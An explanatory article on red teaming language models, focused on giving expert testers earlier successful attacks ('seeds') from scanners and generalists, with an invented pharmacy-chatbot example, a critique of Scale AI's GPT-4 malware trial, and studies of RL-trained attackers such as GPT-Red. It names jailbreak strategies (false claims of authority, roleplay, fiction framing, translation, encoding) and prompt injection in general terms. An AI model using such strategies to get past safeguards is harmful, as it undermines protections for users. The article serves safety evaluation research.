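# Seeding expert red teaming with successful attacks from automated methods and generalists

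## Red teaming, its three kinds of tester, and what a seed is

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful or forbidden behaviour, in order to find its weaknesses. The AI field borrowed the term from cybersecurity, which took it from the military. In cybersecurity, a "red team" imitates an attacker's tactics against a particular computer system, according to CSET's *How to improve AI red teaming*. AI companies now widely use red teaming before they release a model. OpenAI has worked with outside specialists on it since the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

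The testers can be software, people who are good at breaking AI models, or professionals who know the harm in question, such as physicians and security engineers. In a seeded exercise, the professionals start from attacks that have already worked for the software or the non-specialists.

### A worked example

Suppose a chain of pharmacies puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot may explain what a medicine is for, and it must never tell a customer to take more than the leaflet allows. Before the launch the chain has it tested. (The case is invented, and so are its figures.)

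Testing starts with a scanner, a program that sends prewritten prompts and checks the replies. Out of 500 prompts about painkillers, 20 get the chatbot to name a dose above the limit. The replies are clumsy, and most of the prompts look like nothing a customer would write. A woman who has spent years getting around chatbot safeguards, but has no medical training, reads the 20 prompts and notices that several include a false claim that somebody in authority has already approved the dose. She works that idea into a natural four-message conversation, which succeeds in 8 out of 10 tries. She marks the problem as minor because the dose is only slightly over the limit.

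Then a pharmacist reads the conversation. The customer also mentions a cold remedy, which the pharmacist knows contains the same painkiller, so taking both could damage the liver. He tries the same approach on a heart medicine, whose useful and dangerous doses are much closer together, and the chatbot gives in again.

The chatbot is the *target model*, the AI system under attack. An *attack* is a prompt, a conversation or a planted text (such as instructions hidden in a web page the model will read) meant to make the target model fail. The scanner is an *automated method*, software that produces attacks without a person writing each one. Such methods range from fixed templates to AI models trained as attackers. The woman is a *generalist*, who is skilled at attacking models but has no special knowledge of the harm. The pharmacist is an *expert*, who has that knowledge through their profession.

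A *strategy* is the general idea behind an attack, which many differently worded attacks can share. The invented approval is the same strategy whether the scanner, the generalist or the pharmacist uses it. The pharmacist therefore used an existing strategy to find a new failure in the attack on the heart medicine.

The *judge* decides whether an attack succeeded. It can be a person, a model or, at its simplest, a rule in the scanner that looks for a number above the limit. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the fraction of attacks that the judge marks as successful. The scanner's rate is 20/500, or 4%, and the generalist's is 80%. *Severity* is a separate score for how much harm the output could do. When the pharmacist read the generalist's conversation, its severity went from minor to serious, while its success rate stayed at 80%.

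A *seed* is an earlier successful attack that an expert receives as a starting point. The generalist's conversation became a seed when the chain gave it to the pharmacist. A task that comes with a seed is a *seeded task*. If the chain had asked him to attack the chatbot without a seed, that would have been an *unseeded task*.

The literature also uses "seed" in a nearly opposite sense, for material that passes from people to machines, whereas in seeded expert red teaming it passes from machines and generalists to experts. Ahmad and colleagues describe prompts from human testers as seeds from which a model generates a larger test set, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft software that makes variations of a "seed prompt". In Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), experts likewise probe a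 model first, and a language model then turns their inputs into hundreds or thousands of variants.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of success rates compare different quantities, as if a drug trial compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. The easiest mismatch to see comes from repeated tries. If each try at a question works 4% of the time and the scanner gets ten independent tries, at least one succeeds about 34% of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰), even though the chatbot is no weaker. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, counted this way in an experiment with OpenAI's automated attacker, scoring a test case as a success if at least one attack on it worked.

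Chouldechova and colleagues also separate the judge from the criterion it stands in for, which they liken to an expert's ruling on whether a response violates the stated policy. The judge and the criterion can give different results. For example, the scanner's rule would pass a reply that named a permitted dose of painkiller to a customer already taking the cold remedy.

### How the testers compare

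| | Automated methods | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cents per attack | A dollar or two per conversation for crowdworkers, more for trained testers | Professional time, often many hours per subject |
| Volume | Very large | Large, if the organiser recruits enough people | Small |
| Skill at attacking | Low for templates, high for the best trained attackers | High among trained testers, very uneven in a crowd | Uneven; some have to learn it first |
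| Knowledge of the harm | Unreliable in specialised fields | Little | Professional |

Automated attacks cost far less than attacks by crowdworkers. *AMT-X* (2026), which presents an automated method for multi-message attacks, reports paying model providers about $0.067 per attack, mostly to run the target models. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid most of their crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. The comparison is rough because the figures are four years apart and neither includes the researchers' own time, but a difference of more than twentyfold leaves room for error.

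Testers are harder to rank by their skill at attacking than they used to be. *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Slack, Wang and colleagues), a report from the data company Scale AI, describes automated methods as most useful for testing a model on reworded versions of known problems. The team found many of these methods poor at discovering new attacks, and relied on trained generalists for that. In the team's tests, the generalists reported the highest success rate of any group.

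That picture is out of date for at least one kind of attack. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the target model reads. Wallace and colleagues tested their trained attacker on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest, and it found more working attacks than the human contestants had. The result is OpenAI's own and concerns one family of attacks. The training goals included leaking simulated private data and running untrusted code, and it takes no specialist knowledge to tell whether a file has leaked. The result is weaker evidence about a chatbot that gives bad advice on medicines, because it is hard to tell that the advice is bad.

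Experts keep their advantage in their knowledge of the harm. Slack and colleagues give the example of a model that describes how to make a dangerous chemical but leaves out a critical piece of information. A generalist would see the answer as a complete success for the attacker, but a chemist can see that it would not work. Model judges do not close this gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found them adequate for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that, for some of its test goals, only somebody with specialised knowledge could tell whether the output was really harmful.

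Testers can also lack knowledge of a language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) uses automation partly because human red teamers for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin are so scarce, but it then has to deal with model judges that are unreliable in languages they handle badly.

### Why expert hours are the scarce resource

Experts are scarce, and testing a single subject can take a lot of their time. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* estimates that specialists in a field and specialists in language models need to spend 100 hours or more working together with a model to understand what it can really do in one domain. Some of that time goes to learning how to "jailbreak" the model, or get past its safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues expect the burden to grow, because judging how risky an answer is takes more knowledge as models improve,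 and getting a harmful answer takes more effort as safeguards improve.

Attacks from automated methods and generalists add to experts' workload, because many of them need expert review. In Slack and colleagues' tests, which concerned malicious software, testers flagged 59% of the generalists' successful conversations as needing domain expertise to evaluate fully. If the same share applied to a batch of 1,000 successful attacks and each review took ten minutes (an assumed figure), experts would spend about 98 hours on reviews before writing any attacks of their own. That is roughly the minimum number of hours Anthropic sets for a domain.

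Scale AI reserved its experts for what the report calls the most valuable activities: validating attacks found by scanners and generalists, building on the successful ones, and inventing new attacks that draw on their field. A seed helps experts build on successful attacks. The pharmacist in the example was not especially good at getting past a chatbot's refusals, and could have spent a day on them before reaching the question of what the dose would do to a patient. The generalist's conversation got him past them at once. So far this is reasoning about how experts spend their time, and it assumes that they use the time saved on refusals to examine the harm.

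### Anthropic's crowdworker study of 2022

Anthropic met most of these problems in an early large study of red teaming, before it released the Claude models. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn of a conversation, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The assistant ran on models of three sizes with four levels of safety treatment, and the worker did not know which model was answering.

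The study produced 38,961 attacks, all of which Anthropic published. The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. Among models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed no clear trend with size.

The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Roughly 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks. Because workers were paid per task, some reused a template, such as a request for an insulting word for a given group beginning with a given letter, and changed only the group and the letter. The ratings were also inconsistent. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement among them and the original worker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure.

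Some workers asked the assistant how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues admit that they did not know whether the workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. The researchers suggested bringing in specialist organisations or letting workers flag conversations that needed an expert. Scale AI's testers later flagged conversations in this way.

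The published data covered nearly 39,000 attempts but lacked at least two broad kinds of attack. Nobody in the study asked for a harmful program, although the models had learned from Python code. The researchers thought that more domain experts among the testers might have led to such attacks. The data also lacked "roleplay" attacks, which ask the assistant to act as a malevolent character. Anthropic's staff discovered that these could succeed while trying the models informally.

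The researchers could have mentioned code in the instructions. They gave the workers a short list of example topics but otherwise left the choice of topic open, because they feared that more guidance would discourage creativity. They wrote that they did not know the right balance between the two.

### Worse failures or more copies

A seed is a far stronger hint than a list of topics, so the same doubt applies more strongly. The pharmacist might use the generalist's conversation as a starting point and spend the hours he saves on drug combinations that no generalist would think of. But he might instead write thirty more conversations in which somebody has already approved the dose. His success rate would be excellent, but he might miss other failures, such as the chatbot miscalculating doses for small children whenever a parent gives the weight in pounds. That failure takes no trickery to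 set off, and a pharmacist working without a seed might well have tested for it first.

The attack success rate does not distinguish these two outcomes, and severity does so only partly, since thirty copies of one serious failure would all score as serious. The outcomes differ in *diversity*, which is how many different strategies and failures a set of attacks covers, and how evenly. *Narrowing* is a loss of diversity that occurs because testers stay close to the seeds they were shown. Slack and colleagues compared seeded with unseeded experts directly, so their trial is the natural place to start when asking whether seeding leads experts to worse and more varied failures or to more copies of the known ones.

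## The experiment that compared seeded and unseeded experts

Slack and colleagues ran the experiment to try out a procedure for testing language models before release. They adapted the procedure from a cybersecurity standard for penetration testing (attacking a computer system with its owner's permission). The testers and the model's owner first agree on the scope and on which risks matter for that model. The attacks then come in three phases.

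In phase 1, software attacks the model. The software may be a rule-based scanner that fills in templates, a language model trained to write attacks, or a program that searches for "triggers", strings of text that look like nonsense but cause an undesirable reply. In phase 2, trained generalists write new attack templates, look for weaknesses specific to the model they are testing, and check some of the model judges' verdicts. They also decide which successful attacks to pass on to an expert. Experts carry out phase 3. Scale AI recruits them from fields such as biology, medicine, economics, cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

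The experts validate attacks, build on the successful ones and invent new ones. The trial provides evidence about the last two tasks, because one group of experts received earlier attacks to build on and the other had to invent all of its own. Slack and colleagues don't report having experts validate the generalists' attacks, which makes the generalists' success rate harder to trust.

The paper is undated. Scale Labs' *Papers*, a list of the company's research, dates it to 5 October 2023, but Scale AI said in a February 2024 press release that the methodology was "published last summer", so a version may have circulated earlier that year.

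### How the trial worked

The target was GPT-4, which the team chose as the strongest model at the time, and the topic was malware. The automated attacks came from Garak, an open-source scanner. Its malware probe generated 240 prompts, and the team ran each one 10 times, producing 2,400 replies.

The 14 generalists had extensive experience of red teaming, though not of malware in particular. The team gave them examples of attack techniques and common types of malware, and asked them to hold an open-ended conversation to get harmful replies about malware from GPT-4. At each turn the model produced two replies, the tester ranked them by harmfulness, and the conversation continued from the more harmful one. Conversations could last up to five turns. The team advised testers to stop once they had succeeded, but most conversations lasted all five.

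The team split the 27 experts, who had experience in information security and computer science, into two projects. Experts in the unseeded project received the same task as the generalists. In the seeded project, some tasks came with a successful attack from Garak or from a generalist. The instructions invited the expert either to use the attack's technique in a new conversation or to dig deeper into the weakness it had exposed. The other tasks had no seed and matched those in the unseeded project.

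The generalists' task came with examples of techniques, so unseeded experts had those to start from. The trial therefore measures what a successful attack adds to a list of techniques. Seeds might have made more difference if the unseeded experts had been given no examples.

### What the team found

Human testers rated the success of their own conversations from 1 to 5, and the team counted a rating of 3 or more as a success.

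| Group | Starting material | Rule for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | 240 generated prompts, 10 samples each | The reply contains code | Lowest of all (no exact figure in the text) |
| 14 generalists | Examples of techniques and malware types | Own rating of 3 or more | 80% |
| Experts in the unseeded project | The same examples | Own rating of 3 or more | 46% |
| Experts in the seeded project, tasks without a seed | The same examples, plus exposure to seeds in other tasks | Own rating of 3 or more | 52% |
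| Experts in the seeded project, all tasks | The same examples, with a seed in some tasks | Own rating of 3 or more | Above the unseeded project, below the generalists (no exact figure in the text) |

Slack and colleagues suspect that the generalists did so well because red-teaming projects select for natural aptitude. The experts were chosen for their knowledge of their field and had some training in red teaming.

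Testers also rated how severe the harm was in their successful conversations, and both groups of experts averaged higher than the generalists. The differences are modest on the chart, where the severity axis runs only from 3.0 to 4.0. When the team read the conversations, they noticed that the experts' attacks often produced more sophisticated code.

To look for narrowing, the team turned the texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software compute the distance between two texts. The mean distance between pairs of seeded tasks did not differ significantly from the mean distance between pairs of unseeded ones. The team also compared the seeded conversations with the generalist conversations that seeded them. Their average cosine similarity was 0.52, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Slack and colleagues concluded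 that most conversations had moved well away from their source.

They also plotted every conversation on a map, with similar conversations close together. Garak's attacks clustered tightly, as expected of attacks built from templates. The seeded experts' conversations covered the largest area, including some of Garak's clusters that other human testers had seldom explored.

Testers flagged 59% of the generalists' successful attacks for expert evaluation, and in most of these the model had produced code. In all the human groups, success became more likely as a conversation went on. Results from the fifth turn are hard to interpret because every failed conversation reached it, while many successful ones had already ended.

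### Who decided that an attack had worked

The generalists' 80% success rate depends on the judgement of people who did not specialise in malware. Combined with the 59%, it means that only about 33% of all the generalists' conversations (0.41 × 80%) were successes that, by the testers' own account, needed no expert to evaluate fully. Many of the other reported successes may also have been real, but nobody with the right knowledge checked them. A security engineer might give a program a 2 because it would not run, while a generalist might give it a 4 because the code looks plausible. Some of the gap between 80% and roughly 50% could therefore come from stricter marking by the experts.

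Self-rating is less of a problem when the two groups of experts are compared, because they had similar backgrounds, but it could still bias the result. Each seed showed the expert an attack that somebody had already counted as a success. An expert whose seed had produced only a vague or broken program might have rated their own attacks more leniently, and one with a very good seed might have rated them more strictly. The trial cannot show whether this happened, because Slack and colleagues report no second rating by somebody who did not know which group a conversation came from. Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that independent reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

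The severity averages have a related weakness because they cover only successful attacks. If generalists count many borderline replies as successes and experts reject similar ones, those replies lower the generalists' average but not the experts'. Experts may well have produced worse malware, as the team's own reading suggests, but the averages would then favour them somewhat even if they had not.

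Garak's score is not comparable with the others because a reply passed its test if it contained code. Harmless code therefore counted as a success, while a dangerous explanation in plain words did not. Slack and colleagues call this definition generous. The human testers also had advantages, since they could adapt over five turns and choose between two replies at each. The low score therefore applies to one template-based probe from 2023, in a setting that suited people better, and cannot be generalized to all automated methods.

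### Two readings of 52% against 46%

The comparison between 52% and 46% is the most interesting one in the trial because both figures cover only tasks without a seed. Experts in the seeded project did better even on these tasks.

One explanation is that they had learned from the seeded tasks. An expert who has studied a working attack can later use its technique in an unseeded task. Slack and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they describe the more successful experts as having "been exposed to the seeded tasks". If they are right, seeds work partly as training, and experts continue to benefit from them in later tasks. This would also make it harder to measure what experts would find unaided, because an unseeded task is no longer a clean comparison once the expert has seen seeds elsewhere.

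The other explanation is that the seeded project had better attackers. Slack and colleagues split the experts into two groups but do not say whether the split was random, and they report no test of skill beforehand. With so few people, even a random split can leave one group more skilled. If the groups were about equal in size, each had 13 or 14 experts. In a group of 13 who do the same number of tasks, if 12 succeed 46% of the time and one always succeeds, the group's average is 50%. With two who always succeed, it is 54%.

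If the experts learned from the seeds, seeding accounts for all of the seeded project's lead over the unseeded one. If the groups differed from the start, about six percentage points of that lead were there already, and only the rest could come from seeds. The text gives no separate success rate for the seeded tasks, so we can't compare them with unseeded tasks done by the same experts. A round of unseeded tasks before anyone saw a seed would have helped to show which explanation is right.

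### How many tasks it would take

The six-point difference could also be due to chance. Slack and colleagues do not report the number of conversations in each group or a statistical test of the difference. If each group had completed 200 unseeded tasks, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +16 points, which includes both no effect and a large one.

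A planner can work out in advance how many tasks a trial needs. The usual convention accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists, and asks for 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real difference of the given size four times out of five. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of tasks in each arm (each group of the trial) is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

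The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.52 and p₂ = 0.46, the term in square brackets is 0.498 and the denominator is 0.0036. The result is about 1,090 tasks per arm, varying by a few with the version of the formula.

That figure holds only if the tasks are independent, as they would be if 1,090 different experts each did one. In practice each expert does several, and results from the same expert tend to be similar because some experts succeed more often than others. The correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if it makes no difference who did a task and 1 if each expert either always succeeds or always fails. With m tasks per expert, the planner multiplies the required number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

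The next table shows how fast this grows when each expert does 20 tasks. It assumes 15 minutes per task and calculates the cost from the hourly rate in *Render Before Reading* (2026), a prompt injection study in which seven expert red teamers worked 144 hours in total for about $20,000, or $139 an hour.

| Correlation ρ | Multiplier | Tasks per arm | Experts per arm | Cost of both arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
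| 0 | 1.00 | 1,090 | 55 | $76,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 2,126 | 107 | $148,000 |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | 3,161 | 159 | $220,000 |
| 0.20 | 4.80 | 5,232 | 262 | $363,000 |

Giving the same few experts more tasks does not solve the problem. However many tasks they complete, k experts can never provide more information than k/ρ independent tasks would, where ρ is the correlation between results from the same expert. With 13 experts in an arm and a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 260 independent tasks, far short of the 1,090 needed to reliably detect a six-point gap. Thirteen experts could reach that number only if the correlation were below about 0.012, which would mean they were almost equally good at attacking models. That is hard to believe, since experts differ a good deal in this skill.

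Detecting a larger gap of 15 points, such as 61% against 46%, takes only about 170 tasks per arm before applying the multiplier. If seeds helped that much on the tasks they came with, a trial with 13 experts in each arm could have detected the effect, provided that the correlation was low and each expert did enough tasks.

### What the diversity result leaves open

Slack and colleagues raised the worry about narrowing themselves and tested for it, which most reports of red teaming don't do. But "not significantly different" doesn't mean that there was no difference. It means that the observed difference would not be surprising if the true difference were zero. With little data, hardly any difference would be surprising, so a small trial will often find no significant difference even if the seeds did narrow the search.

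Suppose seeded tasks had turned out 10% closer together than unseeded ones, with a confidence interval from 25% closer to 5% further apart. The difference would not be significant, because the interval includes zero, but the data would still be compatible with a 25% loss of diversity. To show that diversity is about equal, researchers must state beforehand how much loss they would tolerate, perhaps 5%, and collect enough data for the whole interval to lie within that limit. Slack and colleagues report neither the distances nor an interval, so readers cannot tell how large a loss the data rule out. Mean distance can also stay the same while attacks gather into a few widely separated clusters.

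The similarity of 0.52 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because every conversation in the trial was an attempt to get malware out of the same model, and any two would share vocabulary and subject. If unseeded experts' conversations also had an average similarity of 0.52 to the generalists' attacks, the seeds had no measurable effect on similarity. An unseeded figure of 0.35, for example, would mean that the seeds had made the experts' conversations much more like the generalists' attacks. Slack and colleagues do not report this baseline. They also give no such figure for seeds that came from Garak.

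The map is the best evidence against narrowing, because it shows seeded experts working in areas that other people had not covered. An automated attack may have drawn an expert's attention to a kind of request that no human tester would have thought of. But some of those areas were Garak's clusters, and experts would also end up there if they stayed close to Garak's seeds. The seeds could have widened the group's coverage while narrowing what each expert did on a given task. The comparison was also made by eye, and a group with more conversations would cover more of the map even if those conversations were no more varied.

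### Claims that go further than the results

Slack and colleagues describe the effect of seeding more strongly in the introduction and conclusion than in the results. In the introduction, they write that experts benefited from seeds, "producing the most harmful attacks". In the results, they write only that experts, both seeded and unseeded, produced more severe harm than generalists. This supports using experts but does not show that seeds made their attacks more severe, because the team reports no test of the difference between seeded and unseeded experts.

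In the conclusion, the team credits "automatically generated attacks" with improving the experts' success and harm. But the seeds came from both Garak and the generalists, and the team did not report results for the two sources separately. The improvement might have come entirely from the generalists' conversations, which were natural, ran over several turns and had been written with GPT-4 in mind, or just as easily from Garak's odder prompts. A company deciding whether to pay for generalists or run a free scanner would need to know which source helped. The team also reported no separate results for the two instructions, although using a technique as inspiration invites the expert to move away from the seed and probing a weakness further keeps the expert near it.

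The claim about efficiency is also untested. In the abstract, Slack and colleagues write that combining the three sources let them "more efficiently discover new vulnerabilities". They report success per conversation, but not hours, costs or the number of distinct vulnerabilities. The main argument for seeds is that they save experts the time it takes to get past a model's refusals, but this trial did not measure that time. It also did not account for the generalists' work on the seeds.

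Scale AI had a commercial interest in the outcome. It supplies human labour for AI development, and in *Test & Evaluation* it presented the paper as the industry's first comprehensive method of its kind. Around the same time, the company opened early access to a paid testing service, and reported that OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4, was already using it for red teaming. The team published some numbers that were unfavourable to its experts, and the commercial interest is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, but it is a good reason to want somebody else to repeat the result.

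### No repeat with human experts so far

No such repeat appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Scale Labs lists later red teaming studies, including some on multi-turn human attacks and on models that attack other models, but no title up to February 2026 appears to describe a second comparison of seeded and unseeded experts.

The trial used GPT-4, which has long been superseded, so its figures of 46% and 52% don't show how well experts would do today. By May 2026, the models near the top of Scale Labs' rankings by user preference included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Seeds might help more against a newer model if its refusals take an unaided expert longer to get past, or less if developers fix known attacks so quickly that a seed has stopped working by the time an expert opens it.

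The closest later study with people is *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a tool in which a tester describes a persona, such as a political strategist, and an AI model rewrites attacks from that persona's point of view. Eleven industry practitioners thought aloud while they used it. Deng and colleagues report that the tool made the practitioners' red teaming more effective overall and led them to try directions they would not have thought of alone, even when they did not follow the suggestions closely. This is a mildly encouraging sign that seeds may not narrow what experts try. But the study was small, and it was designed to examine how people work with the tool, not to measure the effect of seeds. The suggestions were also new ideas from a model, whereas a seed is an attack that has already succeeded.

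In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI attackers in place of people. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers and had a model rewrite them for different harms and levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker then followed each version to attack five target models. Across the 20,812 usable results, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't.

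A worked example in the instructions is similar to a seed, and the difference is in the same direction that Slack and colleagues reported. But it supports their result only weakly, because whether a version had examples depended on which of the five original exercises it came from, and those exercises also differed in other ways. Feffer and colleagues call this part of their evidence observational for that reason. They also write that simulations cannot replace research with human participants, which they hope their work will encourage.

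## What automated methods and generalists supply

In the GPT-4 trial, every seed came from a template scanner or from a generalist's conversation. Organisers can now also use attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, and software agents that query the target, read its reply and try again. The source affects what an expert can learn from a seed and how many different strategies the seeds include.

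### Template scanners

Garak, the scanner in that trial, is built from *probes* and *detectors*. A probe sends prompts known to cause a certain kind of failure, and a detector searches the reply for signs of that failure, usually by matching fixed text patterns. Microsoft's PyRIT and Promptfoo do similar work. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, such toolkits now offer hundreds of ways to score replies and transform prompts, for example by encoding a request, translating it into a less common language or adding a persona.

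A successful scanner prompt is a short seed with fixed wording. An expert can tell from it within a minute that an old technique still works on a new model. But nobody wrote the prompt for that model, and two hundred such seeds may all share one template with different nouns.

Detectors also make mistakes, so a scanner's list of successes leaves out some real ones and includes some that are harmless. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a paper from NVIDIA, reviewed malware attacks that Garak had marked as failures and found code in many of the replies. The detector had missed some Python, and it had no patterns for PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. In other cases the model refused the exact request but wrote part of the program anyway, and only a security expert could assess the result.

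### Attacker models trained to succeed

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, making outputs more likely if they earned a reward and less likely if they did not. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used a common version of the method. One round of it runs as follows:

1. The attacker model receives a harmful request from a public benchmark and writes 16 attacks meant to get the target to comply.
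2. The target answers each attack.
3. A judge model marks each answer. The reward r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
4. The software compares each reward with the average of its group of 16, r̄, and divides by the group's standard deviation σ. The result is the attack's *advantage*, A = (r − r̄)/σ.
5. Training makes the wording of attacks with a positive advantage more probable, and the wording of the others less probable.

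If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The formula doesn't measure whether the four successes resemble each other. Suppose fictional stories and role play work equally well, but the attacker happens to use stories three times as often. Stories then receive about three times as much reinforcement, so the gap widens in the next round. Once all 16 attacks succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The group then has no effect on training, so nothing brings role play back. Tava's method includes a small penalty for drifting away from the untrained model, but the penalty did not prevent a loss of diversity.

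Tava wanted to reproduce such a loss, which Bullwinkel, Kim and others had reported earlier in 2026 for an attacker and a defender that train against each other. Tava used two small, open models, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the defender. In each of three runs, the attacker received 24 updates and the defender 12.

To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 test requests, and computed the mean distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request. *Attack diversity retention* is this distance divided by the same figure for the untrained attacker, so 0.75 means the attacker has lost a quarter of its diversity. At the end of the three runs it was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Before training, the attacker's first attack worked on at most 4% of the requests. After training, it worked on 85%, 58% and 77% of them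 against the untrained defender.

In two of the runs, diversity rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before falling, so an organiser who checked early would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

Tava decided when to stop after looking at the data, when all three runs had fallen clearly below 0.75. Budget also played a part. The measure fluctuates (in one run it rose from 0.66 back to 0.83 within two updates), so stopping at a low point makes the loss look more certain than it is. Tava took the final measurements after deciding to stop, which helps only a little, because 47% to 74% of the attacks in them were identical to attacks from the previous checkpoint.

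Some of the measured loss of diversity also comes from attack length. The attacks grew longer during training, to about twice their original length in two runs, and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention was between 0.68 and 0.72, a loss of about 30% instead of nearly 40%. No run used a different reward for comparison, so the experiment shows that diversity fell under a success-only reward but doesn't prove that the reward caused it.

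Tava's software also sorted the successful attacks into families of strategies. The untrained attacker had only 20 successes, of which 65% asked for the forbidden content in another form, such as a translation or a summary. In the last three rounds of training, 63% of the 5,616 successes presented the request as fiction or as a hypothetical question. The leading family had changed, but its share was about the same. The runs also ended with different distributions, as the leading family had 79% of the successes in one run and only 32% in another. The loss of diversity is clearer among attacks on the same request, where the proportion of near-duplicates rose from under 5% to between 13% and 21%. False claims of authority, the strategy that worked on the invented pharmacy chatbot, had almost disappeared by the end.

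### Rewarding variety as well

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had tried to solve this problem two years earlier in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model write thousands of different goals, each with its own test of success. They then trained an attacker to make several attempts at each goal and rewarded it for attempts that differed from its earlier ones. In one version, only differences in style counted toward this reward. The team isolated style by removing the part of each embedding that reflected the goal. The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo.

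The table gives the results for attacks meant to produce unsafe answers. Higher diversity figures mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example in its prompt | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained on separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, rewarded for variety | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
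| The same, rewarded for variety of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The attacker rewarded only for success almost always succeeded, but its attacks were nearly identical. The last version's success rate was 17 percentage points lower and its attacks were much more varied, though results differed a good deal between training runs.

The improvement in the table is less impressive than it looks because a general moderation filter decided whether an attack had succeeded. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks had achieved their assigned goals, the success rate was 15% for the version with separate goals and 3% for the versions with several attempts. The attackers had mostly learned to set off the filter regardless of the goal. A fraud specialist could therefore receive a seed labelled "embezzlement" that had produced some other kind of unsafe text.

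The NVIDIA team tried a diversity reward in 2026, with mixed results. For each type of harm, a large model wrote specific examples and ways to disguise the request, and a small attacker model learned to turn each pair into an attack. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the types of harm it had trained on, and from 21% to 29% on new ones. Its successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks, so a higher success rate does not always come with less variety. One likely reason is that the instructions already assigned a different example and disguise each time.

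The team then added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set written by the untrained model. In one configuration, the attacker became more varied and did better on new types of harm, but slightly worse on the ones it had practised. In another, which had been the best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. Each result comes from a single run, and the team did not have the computing budget to try other weightings. An attacker could also earn the reward without varying its attacks, by repeating one that was unlike the reference set.

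### Agents that query the target

Automated agents now attack chatbots much as people do, reading each reply before writing the next message. In the system that Wallace and colleagues built at OpenAI, the attacker writes a draft to a file and sends it to the target through a tool. The tool returns what the target did, often with a judge's feedback. The attacker then edits the draft, and only the final version counts. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising drafts this way succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

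GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, combines this tool with reinforcement learning. OpenAI started with a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained it with roughly as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. In each exercise, the attacker may change one item that the target will read, such as a web page, an email or a file. It earns a reward if the target then carries out the attack's goal, and nothing if the attack breaks the rules of the exercise. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

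Here too, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks in early experiments with a single defender. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single attack would work on all of them. Attacks that an early version had found against one of nine models often failed on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each model. The claim that the finished GPT-Red's attacks are diverse is based on the team's own reading of them, and the paper gives no measurement of diversity comparable to Tava's.

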